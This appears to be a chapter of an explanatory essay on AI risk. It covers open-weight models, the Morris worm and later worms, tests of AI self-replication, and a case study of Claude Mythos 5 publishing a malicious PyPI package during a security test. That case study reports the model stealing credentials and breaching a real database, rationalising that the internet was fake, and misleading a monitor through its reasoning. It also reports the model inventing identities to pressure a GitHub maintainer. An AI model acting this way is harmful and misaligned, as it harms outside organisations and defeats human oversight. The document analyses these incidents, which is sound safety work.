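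Hugging Face had given an example of that last point the week before. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that AI agents had broken into part of Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI later found one of its own models was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events, and first sent parts of it to leading models on their developers' servers. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

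Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The model helped it finish in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days, and none of the stolen passwords in the log had to leave the company. GLM-5.2 was useful here because no developer could refuse the request, which is also why a released model is dangerous in the wrong hands.

Hugging Face adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. AI companies could, for instance, approve trusted investigators in advance and relax the safeguards for them. This would probably work for a well-known technology company, but less well for a small business that hasn't been approved when it discovers that it has been a target for weeks.

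One investigation also can't settle whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI considers the defensive argument overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Epoch AI found some support for this in October 2026, when it showed that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

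Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not sign the letter. In a reply that Anthropic published, he agrees that open weights widen access and give customers more control, and he opposes banning them. But he doubts that wide access necessarily favors defenders. In biology, he argues, a capable model might help an attacker produce a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defense takes years. He wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many signatories sell the chips, hosting or software that open models need.

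The letter relies heavily on the success of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and improve. The comparison holds for finding flaws, because more people can look for them, but it is weaker for repairing them. The owner of a web server wants the repaired version and will usually install it, while someone using a model to plan an attack has a strong reason to keep the version without the repair.

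### Whether secrecy buys only time

If competitors will soon match a model, keeping its weights secret only delays public access to something equally good. The LLaMA leak, for example, brought public access forward by less than five months, because in July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download the model's successor, Llama 2. The leak may have influenced that decision, in which case the delay would have been longer without it.

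The falling cost of AI seems to support the argument. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, its GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the decline at roughly 725-fold.

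*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower decline, of five to ten times a year. Even so, a harmful project that would cost $1 million in computing today would cost $1,000 in about 4.3 years if costs fell fivefold a year, compared with about 2.7 years if they fell 13-fold. Costs also seem to fall fastest at first. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese article on Epoch AI's report, they fall by an average of 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches a given score, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. The article also repeats a warning that a good test score is not the same as useful work.

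However, OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Luna through its own servers, so it can still ban a user or withdraw the model, control it would lose if the weights were public. The cost estimate shows that a capability will soon become affordable, but it is little help in predicting when people will be able to use it without being monitored.

The lag between closed and open models is a better measure of that. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It put the gap in hacking at six to seven months in October. AISI estimated the hacking gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

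These figures give the time since the leading models were as good as the open ones are now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from the time the open models will need to reach today's leaders, which is a forecast and could be longer. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had measured. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat them.

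A delay of about six months can still be very useful, depending on how long the defense takes. Software companies with early access to a closed model could use that time to find and repair many of the flaws it can exploit. By the time an open model caught up, those attacks would no longer work against anyone who had installed the repairs. But six months would cover only a small part of the work of preparing for a new virus.

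The argument also assumes that competitors will release everything they build. Moonshot's removals show that a company can publish a model and still hold back part of what it could have made. A leak can also shorten the delay for the next model, because competitors can study the leaked weights and train their own models on the leaked model's answers.

Finally, the belief that someone else will soon release a model can be self-fulfilling. Suppose each of the 20 groups in the earlier example decides that restraint is pointless, and its chance of releasing the weights rises from 5% to 20%. The chance that at least one group releases them then rises from 64% to about 99%.

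## The Morris worm and later self-copying software

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, then a research network of about 60,000 computers. A worm is a program that can run on its own and send working copies of itself to other machines. Morris's worm broke into computers he had no permission to use, and each copy searched for more. Unlike LLaMA's weights, which spread because people chose to pass them on, the worm spread without any further human decision after Morris released it.

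Morris seems to have expected the worm to go almost unnoticed. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, describes a program meant to demonstrate weak security while taking up very little computing time. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who helped fight the worm, was more cautious about the motive in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991). He found no commands in the worm for damaging files and nothing that would let anyone stop it from spreading.

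### One copy in seven

Several copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so a new copy checked whether another was already running. If it found one, the program chose one of the two at random, and that copy was supposed to quit. An administrator could have exploited this check by running a decoy that posed as an existing copy. To guard against decoys, Morris programmed the new copy to keep running regardless in one case out of seven.

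Accounts differ on how the exception worked. The Second Circuit wrote that the worm copied itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported an existing copy. Spafford, and Seeley in *A Tour of the Worm*, studied the code and found that one copy in seven skipped the check and became "immortal". The code is better evidence than a court's summary, but either way, the more copies arrived at a machine, the more of them stayed.

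Morris underestimated how many copies would arrive at each machine. According to Spafford's chronology, a machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell's computers in seven and a half hours. If every attempt had succeeded, about 32 of the new copies would have been immortal. A trial on a small network would probably not have revealed the problem, because each machine in a group of five has only four others that can attack it, and a copy normally left a machine alone for 12 hours after infecting it.

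Seeley found further causes in the code. A copy that lost the coin toss could keep running for a long time before it quit. New copies also started without their parent's list of infected machines, so they attacked the parent's machine and each other's. Spafford adds that the check could fail on a heavily loaded machine, which let more copies keep running.

Morris had also counted on routine shutdowns. The worm ran only in memory, so switching a computer off killed it, and administrators typically did that every week or two. Seeley's log from the University of Utah shows infections arriving far faster than that. The worm reached the computer science department's main machine at 8:49 p.m. Pacific time and made it unusable in 77 minutes. An administrator, Jeff Forys, killed the copies at 10:20. By 10:41 new ones had pushed the load (roughly, the number of jobs waiting to run) to 27, from a normal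 level below 2. Forys shut the machine down eight minutes later, but by 11:21 it was running again with a load of 37. Each cleanup restored the machine but left it open to reinfection from outside.

### The late warning

Morris soon noticed that the worm was spreading much faster than he had planned and contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. At 3:34 a.m. Eastern time on 3 November, about ten and a half hours after the first logged infection, Sudduth posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list for network specialists. The warning listed three steps for stopping the worm.

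The message got stuck at a relay computer, which its operators had shut down to combat the worm, according to Seeley. *With Microscope and Tweezers*, an account by members of the MIT team that took the worm apart, puts the delay at about 26 hours. But the mail headers it reproduces show the warning reaching MIT at 5:59 a.m. on Saturday 5 November, 50 hours after Sudduth sent it, which is closer to Seeley's "almost two days". The warning came too late to help most sites, which had eliminated the worm by Friday evening, according to the US Congress's audit agency (GAO 1989).

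Signed messages also arrived late. Programmers at Berkeley emailed a first repair just before 6 a.m. on Thursday. Spafford could not read his copy until 8:18 because the worm had overloaded Purdue's machines. He forwarded the repair at once, but his message took more than 12 hours to reach the University of Maryland. Later that day, the network corrupted an improved set of repairs in transit, and many sites did not get a usable copy until Friday.

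The repair time *r* in the earlier inequality has to include the time it takes to deliver the repair. Many sites had disconnected themselves from the network to stop the worm from spreading. GAO considered this effective in the short run, but it lengthened *r* because it also cut those sites off from the instructions for removing the worm.

Prompt delivery of Sudduth's note might not have changed much. The note covered more of the worm's routes than Berkeley's repair and would have arrived about two and a half hours earlier, but it was anonymous and ended with the hope that the whole thing was a hoax. Administrators would have had to trust it and then apply its fixes to each machine by hand, because Morris had no command that could recall the copies.

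### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

Most retellings say that the worm infected 6,000 computers. The number comes from a television interview on the Thursday evening, in which MIT staff told a Boston news crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that about 10% of MIT's 2,000 were infected. *With Microscope and Tweezers* calls the 10% "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to all 60,000 computers to get 6,000. Some explained the calculation, while others wrote that the worm had hit at least that many.

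GAO objected that other sites did not necessarily have the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. It cited a Harvard researcher who had questioned users over the network and put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford wrote that the worm affected less than 5% of machines, which would be fewer than 3,000. But a Stanford administrator said that the worm had reached most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If that is right, Stanford alone had more than 1,250 infections, and the Harvard researcher's lower figure of 1,000 is too low. The evidence supports only a rough total in the low thousands.

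No organization was responsible for counting infected machines, so nobody ever had a list of them to work through. Cost estimates are equally imprecise, with GAO's ranging from $100,000 to $10 million. Most of the cost was staff time and lost computing time. The worm destroyed no files, so administrators could restore the machines to their earlier condition, but they could not recover the days they spent doing it.

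### When a worm grows and when it dies out

Suppose the number of copies doubles every hour, starting from one. After 12 hours there are 2^12 = 4,096. A cleanup then removes 99% of them and leaves about 41. If the cleaned machines are as vulnerable as before, seven hours later there are about 5,248 copies, more than before the cleanup.

A cleanup ten times as thorough would remove 99.9% of the copies, but it would leave about four and gain only about three more hours. To end the outbreak by cleaning alone, people would have to find every copy. Even if they had an independent 99.9% chance of finding each one, their chance of finding all 4,096 would be about 1.7%.

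Repairing the machines so that the worm cannot return is far more effective. Let *R* be the number of new copies that each copy makes, on average, before someone removes it. Then 100 copies are followed by 100*R* in the next generation and 100*R*² in the one after that. The number grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks towards zero if *R* is below 1. *R* is the product of three quantities:

*R* = *a* × *s* × *t*

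Here *a* is the number of attempts a copy makes per hour, *s* is the share of attempts that produce a new copy, and *t* is the number of hours a copy survives. The worm dies out if *a* × *s* × *t* < 1. For example, a copy that makes ten attempts an hour, succeeds with 5% of them and survives for ten hours leaves five new copies, so *R* = 5. If the worm picks its targets at random, defenders can push the success rate below 1%, and so *R* below 1, by repairing more than four-fifths of the vulnerable machines. In general, they must repair a share greater than 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the value before repairs.

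Defenders can therefore end an outbreak without finding every copy. If repairs bring *R* down to 0.8, the 41 surviving copies make about 33 new ones, those make about 26, and so on, for a total of roughly 164 new copies before the spread stops.

This calculation is weak because *R* is an average. If a worm makes one attempt an hour and succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a copy that an administrator removes after a day makes 0.024 new copies on average, while a copy on a forgotten machine can run for a year and make nearly nine. The worm can therefore be close to extinct on maintained machines and still survive on a few neglected ones. From there it can infect any computer that someone connects without the repair or reinstalls from an old disk.

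### Worms that ended, and one that has not

Network monitors recorded the last known infection attempt by the Morris worm in early December 1988, about a month after its release. The worm's design made it unusually easy to eliminate, since restarting a computer removed it and it could infect only two families of machines. Repairs were also public within about a day, which Spafford credits to an informal circle of Unix experts who already knew each other and worked through the night. Making machines immune mattered as much as cleaning them. The worm tried to enter machines at the University of Pennsylvania 210 times in 12 hours and failed every time because none of them was vulnerable.

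Other worms ended because of their own code. Welchia, which spread in 2003, removed a rival worm, tried to install Microsoft's repair, and was programmed to delete itself when 2004 began. The Witty worm of 2004 infected about 12,000 machines, nearly all the vulnerable ones, in roughly 45 minutes. It also overwrote parts of their disks until the machines crashed, which ended the copies running on them. In the formula, Witty had a very short *t* and ran out of new targets, so it ended quickly, but the owners did not get their data back.

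Conficker, a worm for Windows computers, stayed on many machines that nobody cleaned up, long after its creators had abandoned it. Microsoft released a patch in October 2008, about a month before the worm appeared, but Conficker still infected millions of machines. A coalition of companies and researchers took control of the internet addresses that the copies contacted for instructions. This kept the worm's creators from using the infected machines but did not remove the worm. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten counted nearly a million computers still infected six years later and found that national cleanup centers had made no visible difference. In 2019, an estimated 500,000 computers were still infected.

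The coalition could detect infected machines when they connected, but had no right to alter them. The owners had little reason to act, since an abandoned worm rarely causes trouble they notice. The number of infected machines probably fell mainly because people threw old computers away.

### Shai-Hulud

In September 2025, a worm that security companies named Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main registry from which programmers download ready-made packages of JavaScript code. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm stole the access keys on that computer and used them to publish infected versions of the programmer's own packages. It therefore copied itself, unlike the malicious package that Claude uploaded to a public registry in 2026. The worm infected more than 500 packages before GitHub, which owns npm, removed them.

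A central registry makes this kind of worm easier to stop than Conficker. GitHub could delete the infected versions and block new ones without help from thousands of owners, which cut *s* for everyone at once. But a second version of the worm appeared in November 2025 and reached several hundred more packages.

Both versions also posted the stolen keys on public GitHub pages, and the November outbreak created more than 25,000 of these pages. The owners had to cancel the keys, as with any leaked password. Trust Wallet, which makes software for storing cryptocurrency, traced a theft of about $8.5 million in December to company keys that the November worm had exposed, though the infected packages had been gone for weeks. An uncancelled key, like the forgotten machine under the desk, can start the infection again, because anyone who holds it can publish another infected package.

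### Tests of whether AI models can copy themselves

The worms above could exploit only the weaknesses they were programmed to use, which is why the repairs worked. An AI agent that copied itself could look for a different weakness on each machine, so researchers have tested how much of this current models can do.

RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, divides the task of self-copying into four parts: obtaining money and computers, getting hold of the model's weights, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten tries, so if the tries were independent, a model could reach 50% by succeeding about 7% of the time. AISI scored each part separately and did not test whether a model could do all four in sequence.

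Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Their team at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, gave an agent a single instruction to break into another computer, install a working AI model there and start it. A run succeeded if the installed model answered questions. The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs, so they installed a Qwen model instead, which tests the skill but is not self-copying.

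Many models refused the task in some runs, and the published success rates leave those runs out. Including them changes the picture for some models:

| Model | Success when the model did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
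| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The first column probably better indicates what a determined attacker could achieve, since people can remove refusals from an open-weight model in minutes. The second column is closer to what happens when someone simply asks the model.

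Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B once on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland, and from there to India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the team stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working. In separate trials with the larger Qwen3.5 model, the success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third.

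Each machine in the chain had only one target, so the experiment shows a line of copies rather than an outbreak. For *R* to exceed 1 at a 6% success rate, each copy would have to attack at least 17 suitable machines before someone removed it. At 33%, four would be enough. A copy would have time for this. The team cites a median of ten days before organizations detect an intrusion, and at one attempt an hour a copy could make 240 attempts in that time, producing about 14 new copies at the 6% rate.

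A shortage of suitable machines limits these agents much more than time does. The targets in the test had a single simple weakness and none of the usual defenses, and the agents received their addresses. A target also needs expensive graphics processors and room for the weights, about 119 gigabytes for the larger Qwen model. The Morris worm, by contrast, used a 99-line program to get its first foothold on a machine. Air and colleagues think the likely bottleneck outside the laboratory is finding machines that are powerful, reachable and vulnerable, a step they did not test. *R* for such an agent is therefore probably well below 1 today.

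Open-weight models have become better at hacking since those tests, which raises the success rate and therefore *R*. But the strongest ones, such as Kimi K3, are too large for most machines, which lowers *R*. The danger grows mostly when small models improve. Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one processor, did better than a Qwen model more than four times its size.

An attacker can also avoid the hardware problem by copying only instructions. In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated Morris II, a piece of text that made one AI email assistant pass the same text on to the next. The attacker needs no graphics processor to spread text, but the text depends on assistants run by other people, who can filter it or switch the assistants off.

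All of these tests measure whether a model can copy itself or its instructions when someone wants it to. The results are mixed on whether models would do so unprompted. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gave 21 models ordinary jobs under pressure, such as keeping a service running when something threatened to shut it down. More than half showed a marked tendency to start more copies than they should have. These agents already had permission to manage the computers, so they did not have to break into anything. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harsher version, in which an automatic process keeps shutting down the services the agent starts.

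AISI, by contrast, has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, according to Air and colleagues, although success on its replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) calls these tasks "simplified self-replication". The setting may explain the difference in spontaneous attempts. An agent whose job is to keep a service online has an obvious reason to start a spare copy, and its operator may not see the first few copies as a problem.

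Developers have meanwhile loosened their rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic no longer counts autonomous replication among the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not delay a release.

The tests so far also assume that every copy is identical, which helps defenders, because a method that detects or blocks one copy should work on the rest. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explores a different route, in which a model does not copy its weights but writes the code that defines a new model, the code that trains it and its training text. The first experiments use tiny models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, whose only task is to repeat this process. Training a large model this way would take far more computing than copying a file, so it is a much slower way to spread. But the new models can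 differ from the ones that made them, so a fix that stops one generation might not stop the next.

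## A malicious package that ran on 15 systems within an hour

Programmers install most Python software from PyPI, a public registry like npm for JavaScript. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package there during a security test. Unlike the worms, the package spread only because other organizations run programs that automatically install new packages. Removing it from PyPI did not undo what it had done on their systems.

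Anthropic uses such tests to measure how well its models can hack. Irregular, an outside company, built this one, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test machines online. The model also ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's released models, because the test was meant to measure what it could do without them.

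The model learned from a document in the exercise that an employee of the made-up company regularly installed a certain Python package. It decided to publish a harmful package for that employee to install. It spent most of a long session trying to get past restrictions on new accounts, and eventually succeeded.

### How long the package was up

Anthropic did not say in July when the upload happened, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) gives 30 July, the day of the announcement, as a stand-in. Tanrıverdi's report for the German broadcaster ZDF, *Forscher stoppt Späh-Software von Anthropic*, dated the upload to 18 July. In *The recent Anthropic security incident*, a post in his newsletter, the same journalist, writing as Hakan (2026), described how he confirmed the date in PyPI's public log. The timestamp for the new project works out to 11:27 a.m. UTC, on a Saturday.

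Accounts of how long the package was available range from 18 to 90 minutes. In July, Anthropic said it was roughly an hour. In a longer assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic said about 90 minutes, which it corrected the next day to less than an hour. Hakan found in the log that PyPI had quarantined the package, which blocks further downloads, within 18 minutes of publication. His ZDF report instead counts the 18 minutes from when Kamil Mańkowski, a security researcher in Vienna, warned PyPI. In that case the package was available for somewhat longer, because Mańkowski first had to examine the code and write the warning. Both versions can fit Anthropic's corrected figure.

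The accounts also differ on who stopped the package. Anthropic credits PyPI's automatic systems. Tanrıverdi credits Mańkowski, who read the code himself after his automated laboratory flagged the package. Mańkowski receives up to 100 alerts a day, so if his warning stopped the package, the short exposure depended on one person checking alerts on a Saturday.

### What removal left in place

The quarantine stopped new installations, but the package had already run on 15 systems. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check whether they are harmful. Hakan counted 19 downloads made through Python's standard installer that day. This is consistent with the package running on 15 systems, since a computer can download a package without running it.

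These companies' programs fetched the package automatically, so nobody had to choose it. This shortened the detection delay, since Mańkowski's laboratory also analyzes new packages as they appear. But it shortened the undo window even more, because the systems best able to notice a harmful package were also the first to run it.

Most of the 15 companies probably had little to undo, because they could erase the isolated environment and start again. But one company's scanner exposed working credentials (passwords or keys that open other systems). The package sent them to a collection point the model had set up, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

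Undoing this would have taken several repairs. Removing the package from PyPI did not remove the code already on the scanner. Erasing the scanner's environment would remove that code but not recover the stolen credentials. Cancelling the credentials would prevent further use, but the model had already accessed the database. PyPI could only remove the package, and the company had to know about the theft before it could do the rest.

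The organization may not have known about the breach for nine days or more. Anthropic found the incident on 24 July, while searching old transcripts after a similar disclosure by OpenAI, and sent notifications on 27 July. Its models had broken into three organizations in separate tests. Neither of the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. In the earlier inequality, the detection delay *d* was under an hour for the package but possibly more than a week for the credentials. The window *w* for the credentials closed when the model first used them, soon after it published the package.

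In one respect, the damage may be easier to contain than the damage from a leaked salary list, because the intruder was a program whose records Anthropic controls. If the company's data exists only in those records, Anthropic can delete it and nearly restore the company's privacy. The collection point is a bigger worry, because anyone else with access to it might have copied the credentials while they still worked.

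The model also kept going after PyPI acted. It started preparing another harmful package and had not finished it when the session ran out of time.

The package could have done more harm if it had stayed up. Its name resembled that of a popular package that was downloaded about 778,000 times the same day. Hakan suggests that if 1% of those users had installed the wrong one, the model could have collected some 7,800 sets of credentials within a day. That estimate is probably much too high. If all 15 systems belonged to security companies, no ordinary user ran the package while it was available. By the rule of thumb used for the image logs, an average of more than three cases per 18 minutes, or about 240 a day, is unlikely if there were none in 18 minutes. The true figure could be higher on a working day. Even a few ordinary users, though, might have lost more than the scanners did, because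 people rarely install packages in an isolated environment.

### What the model expected to happen

The model intended the package for one recipient, the simulated employee. It did not target the security company and, according to Anthropic, did not know the company existed when it uploaded the package. But anyone can download a package from a public registry, so from the start it could affect people and programs other than the intended recipient.

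The model could probably have predicted that scanners would install the package. When they began to, it correctly described them in its written reasoning as systems that analyze new uploads, and then treated them as a realistic part of the exercise. It apparently had information about such systems but did not take them into account before publishing.

The model briefly considered that the registry might be real. At action 81 of 1,881, it remarked that PyPI's protection against automated registration "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, saying that it did not recognize the organizations that had certified the websites' identities and that the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The certificates and the date were genuine. An unfamiliar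 date is weak evidence of a simulation, because people use a model for months or years after its training data ends. About 1,300 actions later the model published the package without seriously reconsidering whether the internet was real.

When the model wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated, it in effect misjudged every later action as reversible. The operator of a simulation can reset everything, so no action has a lasting effect on anyone outside. On the real internet, an upload can reach strangers whom the operator cannot list.

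Anthropic later replayed the session up to action 81 and asked the model how likely it was that the target was real. It answered 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%.

Even if 5% had been a fair estimate of the chance of attacking strangers, it would have been a good reason to stop, because the only benefit of continuing was a better test result. The model could have first checked whether the internet was real, and still published the package afterwards if it was not. Anthropic found that the model never tested this systematically.

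### From a false belief to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic attributed the incident mainly to the false instruction. It said the model had been wrong, "arguably reasonably", about its surroundings, and considered the incident closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behavior doesn't match what its developers intend. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had described a failure in testing and oversight. Anthropic conceded that, regardless of the model's mistake, it had gone further to publish the package than it should have.

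By September Anthropic had changed its mind and identified two faults in the model. These were biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The company also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what it had written.

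Some of the evidence for bias comes from a test in which Anthropic showed the tool results from the session, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original session, the model had clearly made that judgment in three cases, or about 1%.

Part of that gap is reasonable. The fresh copies saw each result without the preceding context, whereas the original model had worked through an exercise that was supposed to be offline. Someone who trusts that an exercise is offline should discount one odd sign, but not hundreds. Suppose the model had started with a 1% chance that the internet was real, and each independent sign was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten signs would multiply the odds by 2^10 = 1,024, from 1:99 to about 10:1, or a 91% probability. In practice the signs would overlap, so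 the model would have needed more than ten, but it had a very long session in which to see them.

The model also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, even as evidence accumulated that the internet was real. Anthropic paused the session at many points and asked the model about this possibility. Shortly after the model had committed to the upload, it acknowledged the possibility up to 88% of the time. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero around the time of publication. It rose to about 40% after the software shortened the session's history to save space, which suggests that the model's own earlier text was helping to sustain its belief that the internet wasn't real.

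Two smaller effects support the same conclusion. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%.

None of this proves that the model secretly knew the truth. Anthropic also found occasional signs of doubt in the model's internal activity that did not appear in its writing, but treats them as weak evidence because the tools used to detect them can produce false readings.

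A model's error about the consequences of its actions can also delay detection if the monitor relies on the model's explanation. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring systems on the session, the system flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat nothing in the session as real. With the reasoning removed, the system flagged about 50%.

### Replays with different evidence

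Anthropic used resampling to find out what would have stopped the model. In this method, researchers return to a point in the recorded session, change something the model has just seen, rerun the model from there many times and count how often it takes the harmful action.

They first made the surroundings look more real just before the model committed to the upload. The model then said that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. Its behavior hardly changed, and it still acted outside the test environment in roughly 45% of replays. This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation, because if a false belief had been the main cause, weakening it should have reduced the behavior.

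When the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued with its original plan, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Earlier, it seems to have treated any remaining doubt about whether the host was live as permission to continue.

Reminders of the rules also worked, but their effect faded quickly. The researchers told the model to deal only with the systems named in its task. It stopped 90% of the time when this instruction was the last thing it had read, 55% when it had taken one turn since, and 40% when it had taken three. An instruction at the start of a session with 1,881 actions may therefore have little influence near the end.

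These replays have limits. They start partway through a session, after the model has begun to misbehave, which may make it more likely to continue. Another model also has to generate the replies from the outside world.

### The replication

Anthropic therefore also built new tests. In one, the model could solve the task only by going outside the permitted area, onto a realistic but simulated internet. An automated examiner ran the scenario and counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted a harmful file, deceived someone or broke into an outsider's system.

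| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

Mythos 5 did unusually badly compared with the models before and after it. Anthropic emphasizes that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 improved on it, which is true, but both did somewhat worse than Opus 4.6, so the table doesn't show steady progress.

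Anthropic warns against reading the percentages as rates for ordinary use. The examiner tries to provoke bad behavior, and nobody knows how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. The ranking of the models may also depend on details of how the examiner works. In every harmful run, the model considered at least part of the situation fake, and in this test it was right. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model accepted that the computers were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors.

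That last caveat makes the newer models' lower rates harder to explain. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice they are being evaluated. A model may behave more carefully if it expects its conduct to be graded, but it may behave worse if it concludes that nothing around it is real, as Mythos 5 did.

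A later test used a different measure, so its figures are not comparable with those in the table. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports how often models misused resources outside deliberately weakened test environments. Mythos 5 did so in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2. These results are better evidence of real improvement, although they too come from Anthropic's own simulated scenarios.

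### A misconfigured test or a failure of judgment

Many outside observers have blamed the test setup. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a commentary for the security company Sophos, McKerchar draws the same lesson as from OpenAI's earlier breach, which he considered mainly a failure of containment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that one partner had built all the tests in which Claude models reached real systems this way, and concludes that the problem lies with the suppliers of such tests. Industry critics quoted in Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) blame security lapses at AI companies. The public malware record for the package, OSV's *MAL-2026-10779*, mentions a "wrongly configured test environment".

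They are right that the misconfiguration was necessary for the incident. A machine without a connection could not have published anything, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented what happened. Disconnecting a machine is also much easier than improving a model's judgment. The instructions were also at fault, because they included an order to attack something but no list of systems that were off limits.

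The misconfiguration explains why the model's actions had real effects, but not why it chose them. In a second case, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In one of those runs, it submitted malicious code to a real GitHub project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in replays from one point in that run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time.

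AISI also found that Mythos 5 continued after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. In the replays of the PyPI session, by contrast, one clear statement was enough to stop the original plan. The situations were different, but given both findings, it is unsafe to assume that the model would have behaved well if it had known the truth.

Anthropic's decisions in training and releasing Mythos 5 may also have contributed to the model's poor judgment. The company trained two versions, one of which practiced on impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. It released the other, partly because its employees found it more usable, and now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations or have no contact with the real world, and the company suspects that this may bias its models towards assuming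 a simulation when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that nothing was real, which was correct in those episodes. Such excuses became rarer as training went on, and Anthropic has not established that training this way caused the incident, but it could plausibly teach a model that doubtful situations are usually harmless.

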